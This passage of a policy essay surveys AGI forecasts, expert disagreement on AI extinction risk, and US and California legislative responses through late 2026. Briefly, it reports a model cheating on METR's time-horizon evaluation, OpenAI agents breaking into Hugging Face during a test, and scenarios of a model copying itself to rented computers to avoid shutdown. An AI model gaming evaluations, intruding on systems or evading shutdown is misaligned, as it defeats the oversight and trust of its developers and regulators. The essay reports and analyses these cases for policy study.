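| LEAP's experts | Spring 2026 | All mainly non-physical occupations, better than 90% of professionals | 2050, if AGI comes before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project | Spring 2026 | All the coding at a leading AI company | 2028 to 2030 |
| Cybernews' researchers | October 2026 | A wide range of intellectual tasks, as well as a well-trained person | 2029 to 2031 |

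Much of the spread comes from differing definitions. An AI that writes all of one company's code could arrive years before one that can do every office job, so the AI Futures Project and LEAP could both be right. The two AI Impacts dates are 56 years apart, although if a machine could do every task better and more cheaply than people, it could presumably do every occupation too. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large.

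LEAP's experts give a later date than AI Impacts' researchers, even though two differences between the surveys should have made LEAP's date earlier. LEAP's target is easier because it leaves out physical work, and LEAP collected its answers more than a year later, after most forecasts had moved earlier. Its date may be later because its experts include economists and policy specialists, while AI Impacts asks only people who publish AI research.

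LEAP's forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 also assumes that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert put the chance of that agreement at 80%, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and it reaches 50% after 2050.

In AI Impacts' surveys, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task by 2061 when asked in 2016, by 2047 in 2023, and by 2042 in 2024. If they had always placed such machines 45 years ahead, as they did in 2016, the 2024 estimate would have been 2069.

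Two forecasts can appear to clash when they are about different events. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists two forecasts as evidence that AI progress may accelerate. In August 2025, experts and superforecasters gave an 8–20% chance that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. The second event could happen without the first if the AI worked slowly or ran short of chips.

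Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of leading AI companies. AI Impacts thinks its own survey probably under-represents company staff, because their employers publish less than they used to, so its forecast dates may be later than a fuller sample would give.

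### The case for slow change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI will transform the economy but expect this to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building it into a useful product and getting people to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for decades, until they redesigned their factories around them. A hospital has to learn how an AI system fails before relying on it, and it can't rush this because mistakes can injure patients. The Carnegie Endowment's map of the debate about AI and work places Narayanan and Kapoor among "the patient" and Dario Amodei among "the alarmed".

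Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence automatically gives a machine power over people, who will have AI tools of their own. They made the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections. By the summer of 2026, AI systems had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters. Matching them doesn't refute the prediction, but a clear AI lead over the next few years would.

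The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that an AI company can skip the slow stages of adoption. It can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, without persuading a hospital or a regulator. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before suggests this already matters, though METR could publish little of its evidence. Attackers don't wait for institutions to adapt either. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore gives a labour minister more reason for calm than it gives a minister responsible for cyber defence.

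In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander forecasts AI's capability and its adoption separately. He gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He also gives a 50% chance that, less than ten years after reaching that point, AI will be doing half of those jobs in practice. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread through most workplaces, and he thinks AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way.

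### The limits of language models

Yann LeCun argues that systems trained to predict text will never reach human-level intelligence, however large they become. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has an independent chance *e* of sending the answer off course, and the model cannot recover, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

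If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of introducing an error, a 1,000-token answer will be correct about 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 tries. LeCun wants researchers to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves, for example from video, and use that knowledge to plan.

But newer models can recover from such errors by checking their work and going back. If a model caught 99 of every 100, an answer of 10,000 tokens would stay correct about 90% of the time. This may partly explain why METR's time horizons have grown from minutes to hours. However, METR's tasks mostly let a model test its own work, so LeCun's argument still has force in physical jobs and in work where mistakes are hard to notice, such as legal advice.

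Gary Marcus is more concerned with unfamiliar problems. He thinks language models do well on problems that resemble their training data and fail unpredictably on others, and that more data and computing power will not make them reliable. He has long wanted developers to combine them with explicit rules and symbols. Companies now connect their models to programs that run code or check proofs, and Marcus sees this as support for his view. He may well be right about language models on their own, but that is weak evidence about how soon AGI will arrive if companies are already adding what he thinks is missing.

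Many researchers share these doubts. In the Cybernews poll, 52% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19% were confident that current methods were enough. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 experts and found that 27% agreed that existing methods can produce AGI. According to Portfolio, LEAP's median expert also expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. Sceptics conclude that politicians who treat AGI as imminent are using the companies' timetable, and that most researchers reject it.

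They are right that "AGI by 2027" has never been the consensus. But someone can think AGI needs a breakthrough and expect that breakthrough soon. Two-thirds of the researchers in the Cybernews poll said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 18% must have held both opinions. The poll was small, with 103 respondents, but the combined forecast in AI Impacts' larger 2023 survey also left room for early AGI, giving it a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance only by 2047. Most researchers probably reject the claim that AGI will arrive by 2030, but these surveys don't show that they consider it impossible, and governments have to plan for things that are merely possible.

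### Estimates of the danger

Experts disagree even more about the danger than about the dates. AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer in December 2024 was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the average was 18%. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* (Hanania) reports that the middle half of answers ran from 1% to 25%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) found that the middle 90% of answers to the 2023 survey ran from 0% to 70%.

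A Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts showed similar disagreement, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put the risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 60–80%. Others called the evidence very weak, and some said too little was known to estimate the risk.

Part of this disagreement is about how an AI system could kill everyone. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that making a pathogen depends on getting the sequence, temperature and surroundings right, and that one misplaced piece ruins it. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligent system could trick people into doing the laboratory work. That would give the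 system access to a laboratory but wouldn't make the biology easier, so Xing's objection is a good reason to lower the estimated risk, though not to zero.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that nobody can prove or disprove such predictions. The objection is fair when a warning gives neither a date nor an earlier sign to watch for, as is the case with many warnings of extinction.

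Public accounts of the survey's results often leave out the disagreement. In January 2024, news outlets ran headlines saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In November 2026, Aaron Scher of MIRI told Washington State viewers in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median researcher saw something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all if we keep building it". The survey question also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power, and did not include the words "if we keep building it".

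Hanania looked at the same survey and concluded that "the field can't agree on anything". A reader answered that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction would call for very similar policies, since in either case a government should try to cut the risk by a few orders of magnitude. The reader is right if the measures are affordable. But if a measure is justified only when the risk is above 5%, a government should adopt it at 17% and not at 2%.

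An official who asks a chatbot will hear far more agreement than exists among experts. Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. He thinks the models probably repeat what people have written, including published surveys, so asking several of them adds little.

### Why more argument changes little

The specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament argued for four months, but both groups barely changed their forecasts. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median specialist put it at 3%.

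Agreeing about new evidence would not have closed the gap between the superforecasters and the specialists. Suppose both groups accept that some laboratory result is twice as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. Each should then double its odds, which takes the superforecasters from 0.38% to 0.76% and the specialists from 3% to 5.8%. Their estimates would still differ almost eightfold. To close the gap, they would have to agree on how likely the danger was before the evidence came in, which depends on broad judgments, such as whether AI resembles earlier technologies that people learned to control. In a later project by the same institute, sceptics and worriers both thought AI would probably surpass people by 2100, and they disagreed mostly about what would follow.

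Field suggests instead that some experts are calm about AI risk because they have not encountered the arguments for concern. He asked his 111 respondents how well they knew certain terms and whether they agreed with nine statements about AI. Their answers formed two clusters. Experts in one saw AI as a controllable tool, thought people could always turn it off and considered catastrophic risks overstated. Those in the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation.

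The first of these views was more common among people who knew less about AI safety. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It refers to the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight", which refers to methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought that people could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

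But the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. About ten people in the sample (9%) were safety researchers, most of them from an AI safety fellowship. They knew the terms and were far more worried than everyone else, so they may have produced much of the correlation. Believers also usually know a theory's terms better than sceptics do, even when the theory is wrong. The worry could have come before the knowledge, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers.

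About 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and those interested in safety were probably more likely to reply. He also had participants read one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI, but none of the readings clearly changed their opinions. This is weak evidence against the hope that sceptics only need an introduction to the subject, because the extracts were short.

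In the same survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, so each side can quote the same expert. The two views are consistent, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

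Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments, about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Throughout, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

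This is good evidence that members of the public can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about a committee with limited time or a funder with a fixed budget, because spending more on one problem leaves less for another. The experiments also measured opinions right after people had read a few headlines, so they can't show the effect of years of such coverage.

Other evidence makes it unlikely that extinction dominates discussion of AI. In AI Impacts' survey, 83% of researchers were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Most of the members' questions at the House roundtable in April 2026 were about things already happening. This evidence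 doesn't show how funders or legislatures would have divided their money and time if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### What a minister can draw from a divided panel

A minister who hears that experts disagree may reasonably want to wait until they know more. Waiting saves the cost of acting against a danger that turns out not to exist, but the harm may arrive in the meantime. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real and *h* the chance that, if it is, the harm occurs during the wait. As before, acting costs *C* and prevents a share *r* of the loss *L*. If the wait would settle whether the danger is real, waiting is cheaper on average when

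*C* × (1 − *p*(1 − *h*)) > *p* × *h* × *r* × *L*.

If the danger has a 10% chance of being real, waiting a year to adopt the earlier measure, which costs 1 and prevents half of a loss of 100, is better when *h* is below about 18%. For a lighter measure that costs 0.1 and prevents a quarter of the loss, waiting is better only when *h* is below about 4%. The same disagreement among experts can therefore justify delaying an expensive law but not a cheap reporting rule.

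This assumes that the minister will know more at the end of the year. If she doesn't, she will face the same choice after a year without protection. The tournament suggests that more debate will not help much, but a test might. Some sceptics, for instance, have said they would raise their estimates if an evaluator found that models could copy themselves and avoid being switched off. Waiting makes sense if someone is running such a test.

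She also has to combine the panel's answers into a single value of *p*. If nine advisers say 1% and one says 70%, the median is 1% but the average is almost 8%. Someone who trusts all ten equally should use the average, because the one worried adviser may be right, in which case the loss would be very large. For the same reason, AI Impacts' average of 18% is more relevant to this calculation than its median of 10%. But one careless or attention-seeking respondent can shift an average a lot, so she should ask the worried adviser for reasons before using it.

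A wide spread of forecast dates is a reason to start preparations that are slow and would be useful whichever date is right. A government that needs five years to build a capable testing institute can start hiring without deciding between 2030 and 2050. It has much more reason to hesitate over an indefinite ban on new models, which would sacrifice a great deal if the sceptics were right.

Experts also agree more about some measures than about the danger itself. When AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of global AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. Yet 72% wanted more research on AI safety. In late 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several people who wrote *AI 2027* published a joint statement supporting transparency, audits and better government knowledge of what AI companies are doing, though they still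 disagreed about how fast AI would change the world.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks, with and without pragmatic countermeasures. The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, but only five if governments and companies took those measures. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so the result is weak evidence about extinction. It does suggest that experts expect ordinary precautions to help.

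Before relying on the calmer experts, the minister should ask what they assume governments will do. Another of Hanania's readers pointed out that some forecasters may give a low risk because they expect governments to restrict dangerous AI. If she cites their estimates as a reason not to legislate, she removes one of the reasons the estimates were low.

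## Why accepted warnings often do not lead to action

A minister can believe a warning and still not act on it. Scholars of intelligence and conflict prevention have studied this for decades, because many governments were warned before a surprise attack or a massacre. The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that in the best-known intelligence failures, the leaders who received the intelligence made the crucial mistakes more often than the people who collected or analysed it. In *Warning about War* (2019), Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto treat a warning as an attempt to persuade, so its success depends partly on who gives it and how. They resist the usual explanation that leaders lack political will.

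### Four steps from warning to response

For a warning to lead to action, an official has to notice it, believe it, rank it above rival problems and find something feasible to do. Suppose the chances of these steps are 90%, 60%, 30% and 20%, each assuming the previous ones have happened. The warning then leads to action about 3% of the time. If researchers persuaded every official who noticed the warning, the figure would rise to only 5.4%. Doubling the chance that the official finds something feasible to do would instead raise it to 6.5%.

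Officials may overlook a danger because their own procedures exclude it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than once in 100,000 years. In late 2026, a civil servant who followed the two-year rule would omit a danger that experts expected in 2030, however well she understood it.

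Officials find a warning harder to believe when they suspect the researchers' motives, when past forecasts were wrong, or when experts disagree. Those who do believe it must still rank it against problems that already have victims, deadlines and angry constituents.

A government can take a danger seriously and still have the wrong plan for it. British officials ranked an influenza pandemic first on the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but they had not planned for people spreading a virus without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19.

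### An experiment with earlier dates

Researchers who give an early date often hope it will make a danger seem more urgent. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested a version of this idea on 2,440 American adults in March 2024. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), they randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth read no date.

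Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own and other people's jobs, said how worried they were, and rated policies such as limits on automation. The dates hardly changed their expectations or their support for retraining and a universal basic income. The results on worry are less clear. According to the university's summary, shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suspect that 2060 seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption.

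If the four groups were equal, each had about 610 people. On a yes/no question that split opinion evenly, a difference of less than about six percentage points between two groups could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a small one.

The most important limit is that Menon and Zhang tested the public, not officials. A voter who reads that AI may take her job in two years can do little about it, while a minister can commission a plan and has staff who will raise the subject again. The forecasts were also about jobs rather than attacks or loss of control, and each participant read one short text. Menon and Zhang did not test how much a forecast's credibility mattered and could not track participants' opinions over time.

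Americans cared a great deal about AI by November 2026. In an exit poll cited in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Neither poll shows what caused the concern, but the data centres and AI break-ins of the previous months are more likely causes than a forecast date.

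### The evidence dilemma

Officials who believe a warning may still want better evidence before they choose a measure. They then face what the *International AI Safety Report* calls the evidence dilemma, a choice between acting too early and acting too late. Slow legislation makes this dilemma worse. Suppose researchers need six months to establish that a model is dangerous, lawmakers need a year to pass a law, and an agency needs another year to put it into force. If time horizons double every 131 days, the models in use when the law takes effect will have horizons about 125 times as long as those of the models researchers studied. With the slower doubling time of 196 days, they will be about 25 times as long. Amodei made a similar complaint in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that policy, "and especially legislation",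 moves very slowly, and in his own essay he worried that early government actions were at least a year out of step with AI.

This delay is a reason to start early, but it doesn't show which measure to start with. Yann LeCun, for example, told TVW that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because AI will mediate all the information people receive. If he is right, a licensing law that left three companies in charge could do more harm than the accidents it was meant to prevent. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues from the history of the internet that early design choices have lasting effects, and concludes that governments should assess risks early. But a badly designed early rule could last just as long.

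The California report recommends starting with policies that generate evidence. A duty to report incidents, for example, imposes a fairly small burden and gives lawmakers data for later decisions. The report also counts modelling, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, so lawmakers do not have to wait until people are harmed. This approach eases the dilemma when harm begins with small, visible incidents, but it would help much less if the first serious incident were catastrophic.

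### Competition with China

Some people accept that advanced AI is dangerous but refuse to slow down because China might not. President Trump put the argument bluntly when he told technology executives in September 2026, "You're going to have a winner, or you're going to have a loser," according to *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026).

Amodei disagrees with Trump about the danger but uses a similar argument. He announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, but called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports his estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

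By that estimate, a six-week delay uses up an eighth to a quarter of the lead. Amodei also wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next, according to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*. If each wait delayed progress by its full length and China did not slow down, the lead would be gone after two to six generations of models. An indefinite pause by the United States alone would eventually use up any lead.

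The China argument is therefore a strong objection to a long pause by one country. But it doesn't support politicians who cite China against regulation in general, because some rules, such as a duty to report incidents or to keep a way of shutting a system down, need not delay research much.

It also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first can control it. Let *A* be the loss from an AI that nobody controls and *B* the loss from an authoritarian government's winning the race. A delay is worthwhile when

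*a* × *A* > *b* × *B*,

where *a* is how much the delay lowers the chance of losing control and *b* is how much it raises the chance that the authoritarian government wins. Someone who thinks the first superintelligence will escape control no matter who builds it gains nothing by winning. However, that person gains nothing from a one-sided delay either if China then builds the same thing, because *a* is close to zero. Amodei avoids the problem by assuming that AI can be made safe, and says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

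An international agreement is the obvious alternative for people who believe in the danger but distrust a one-sided pause. Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while governments negotiate an agreement with China. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, told the progressive news site Common Dreams that China worries about extinction too. That may be true, but each side would still need a way to detect secret training by the other.

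The US government has not followed the China argument consistently. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Still, a government that put the race first would probably have been slower to approve the sales.

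### Congress in September 2026

Congress returned from summer recess on 14 September, days after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's first essay. The House had four working days left before its members left to campaign for the midterms. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session on AI.

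Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, opposed emergency legislation. He told CNN that if Congress "just races in" to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that he wanted lawmakers to sit down with AI executives instead, and to treat AI as they had treated earlier technologies. In Gold and Wu (2026), *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, he calls this a "partnership" with the companies.

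Johnson had a fair point about haste. A complicated law written in four days would probably have contained serious mistakes, and the evidence dilemma is a good reason to fear locking them in. But Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced their AI Kill Switch Act in July, and Johnson's objection to an emergency session does not explain why the House had not already debated it.

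People who accepted the same warning disagreed about the remedy. In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating a safety bill with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that people familiar with the talks considered the bill the only realistic chance of a law before the midterms. OpenAI supported the talks, but Anthropic, some Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself.

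Congress had dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). But on 15 September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was hard to reach and that Trump opposed regulation. A day later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the midterms as essentially gone.

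### What moved and what did not

The table gives the latest reported position of the main proposals between mid-September and 2 December.

| Proposal | What it would do | Where it stood |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Make developers able to shut down their systems, and let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown | In a House committee on 26 November |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Set national rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, and limit state rules | Under revision, with no new text by 26 November |
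| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until new rules exist | In a Senate committee since September |
| Bipartisan Senate safety bill | Require tests for catastrophic dangers and reports on them | No published text in mid-September |
| Kill-switch bill (Kennedy) and safety bill (Hawley) | Shutdown powers; safety rules | No timetable for a vote on 15 September |
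| Chip export limits | Restrict sales of advanced chips to China | Proposed for the annual defence bill on 1 December |
| Permits and energy bill (Capito and others) | Change federal permits and protect electricity customers from data-centre costs | Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance it |

None of these accounts records a vote on an AI safety bill in either chamber. Stanciuc reports that senators expected no progress on the three Senate bills from Kennedy, Sanders and Hawley (*Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

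The proposals that advanced furthest had practical advantages. Voters pay electricity bills and can see a data centre from the road, and in November they approved 46 of 47 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Supporters of chip controls could attach them to a defence bill that Congress passes every year, and the controls would slow China rather than American companies. A safety bill had none of these advantages, even though many members of Congress believed in the danger.

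The executive branch did slightly more. In August it introduced a voluntary security review of advanced models before their release. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right later asked it to publish how the review works, because outsiders could not tell what the government was checking.

### After the midterms

The Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44. They will take control in January 2027. Ending debate on most Senate bills takes 60 votes, so they will need at least four Republican senators. To override a veto by Trump, they will need 67 votes in the Senate and up to 290 in the House, which means 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

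Sanders thinks Trump might be persuaded, because "he changes his mind every day". Cruz said he hoped the two parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. These statements are reasons to expect serious negotiations, but they are weak evidence that a law will pass.

The Democrats also have to decide who will write the bill. AI affects security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, so several committees have a claim to it. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a special Senate committee. "There's a perception that we haven't done anything," he said, three years after Senate Democrats formed a working group on AI. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Cruz, whose committee would lose responsibility for AI, thought the plan made no sense. Sanders, who is in line to chair the committee on health, education and labour, did not immediately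 endorse it either. In the House, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a similar panel to protect their own powers. Members can therefore delay each other even if they all consider AI the top priority. More than two dozen House members formed a cross-party caucus on AI safety, which can prepare bills and react to incidents but cannot pass legislation.

The warnings grew more urgent in late November. Geoffrey Hinton said Congress had "maybe a year" left. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that what humanity did in the next year would matter greatly. Fithian noted that Wang did not say that Meta would slow down or that the government should make it. An official who fully believed Wang's warning would still not have learned from it what to do.

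Yassamin Ansari, who had raised other concerns at the House roundtable in April, now wanted Congress to make a pause in advanced AI its top priority. She said it could not wait until 2027.

On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, points out that only the president can formally declare one. The speech changed no law, and no vote followed. Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill in January, because unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends.

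Sanders anticipated the charge of alarmism and answered that he would "rather be safe than sorry". That is a good reason for minor precautions, but his bill would ban one technology and pause another, so its supporters have to show that the danger is large enough to justify these measures. He also said most scientists believed AI could become smarter than people in the very near future, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). That claim roughly fits the small Cybernews poll but fits poorly with AI Impacts' much larger surveys, where researchers' central date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the December 2024 survey.

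### California's laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI safety laws in September 2026, while Congress was still debating. Senate Bill 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations by 1 January 2028 to assess the risks of new frontier models. Assembly Bill 1405 requires a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from selling covered audits.

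Two years earlier Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, which would have required a kill switch. He then asked three scholars to prepare what became the California report. It was published in June 2025 and took no position on any particular bill. The new laws don't require a kill switch. They set up institutions that can check companies' claims, which people can support whether they expect AGI in 2030 or 2060.

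California also faced fewer obstacles than Congress. It did not have to settle American policy towards China, and its governor was willing to sign a bill. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a modest bill would have passed in Congress.

Passing a law also does not guarantee timely or effective action. The first deadline is about 16 months after September 2026. If time horizons kept doubling every 131 days, they would grow about thirteenfold in that period. Nobody yet knows whether the new organisations will have enough access and skill to be useful. Congress could also weaken the laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, although Trahan has since proposed keeping state laws that are stricter than the federal one.

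### Commitments that wait for a measurement

A government can also commit now to a specific measure it must take if a test shows that a model has a particular dangerous capability. Some AI companies have voluntarily adopted such if-then commitments. Mengesha and colleagues describe the tests as tripwires rather than forecasts, because nobody has to predict when a model will pass them.

The earlier arithmetic shows why this can help people with different timelines agree. Suppose a measure costs 1 and prevents half of a loss of 100, and two officials agree that a model able to carry out some attack would bring a 10% chance of that loss. One thinks such a model has an 80% chance of arriving by 2030, and the other thinks the chance is 5%. The first expects acting today to save 4 and the second expects it to save only 0.25, so they disagree about whether the measure is worth its cost. If they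 wait until a model passes the test, both will expect acting to save 5, because the estimate no longer depends on when such a model will arrive.

If a response takes time to prepare, officials who use a tripwire still have to choose a growth rate to decide where to set it, unless they prepare the response in advance. Suppose the danger begins when models reach a time horizon of 160 hours, and the government needs a year's notice. The tripwire then has to be at about 23 hours if horizons double every 131 days, 9 hours if they double every 89 days, and 44 hours if they double every 196 days.

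People may also disagree about whether a model has crossed a tripwire. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating. If the tripwire had been set at 23 hours, the company could have argued that the model was well below it, while a critic could have argued that the model was at more than ten times the limit.

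Chance adds to the problem when testers make few attempts. Suppose a rule applies to any model that completes a simulated attack in at least half of its attempts. A model with a true success rate of 40% would wrongly trigger the rule in about 37% of tests with ten attempts, but in only about 3% of tests with 100 attempts. More attempts would not help if the company had given the testers an old version of the model.

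Without an agreed test, anyone can claim that a model has crossed the threshold. In August 2026 Sanders told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that AI had reached "a critical threshold" and that they should honour their past commitments by pausing. In the passage Common Dreams quotes, he relied on the CIA director's comparison of AI models to digital nuclear weapons. That comparison may be a fair expression of alarm, but it can't establish whether a company has broken its commitments, because it isn't a test result.

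Companies can also change the commitment. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk ratings in 2025, so nothing could have triggered a rule that depended on that rating. Some revisions are sensible, and the California report recommends that governments update thresholds, and even replace the underlying measure, as technology changes. But outsiders have good reason to doubt a commitment when a company revises its threshold shortly before a model reaches it. A regulator could reduce that doubt by approving changes before anyone has tested the next model.

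Mengesha and colleagues find that companies' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. They argue that without enforcement, commercial pressure tends to defeat voluntary restraint. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small example of the verification problem. The critic at techtrenches.dev believes the company did move the date, because it had also disclosed a delay to investors, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk. But only Anthropic knows the original schedule and decides when its safety work is good enough to resume.

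Amodei now wants such commitments in law. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that under his proposal, government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that proved too dangerous. OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Amodei's proposal is easier to turn into a rule because testers can already measure some dangerous abilities, while there is no agreed scale for intelligence above the human level.

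Lawmakers can still choose the wrong conditions for triggering a response. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown after certain incidents. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems a company offers to others. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to it.

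Mengesha and colleagues suggest that officials look for such gaps by imagining a specific incident, such as an unreleased model copying itself to rented computers, and asking who would detect it, which agency would be in charge and what legal powers that agency would need. The researchers have tried their full method on only 13 of 65 government capabilities, so their rankings of what to prepare are very tentative. But even without rankings, officials can check whether a draft bill would have given anyone the power to stop the Hugging Face attack.
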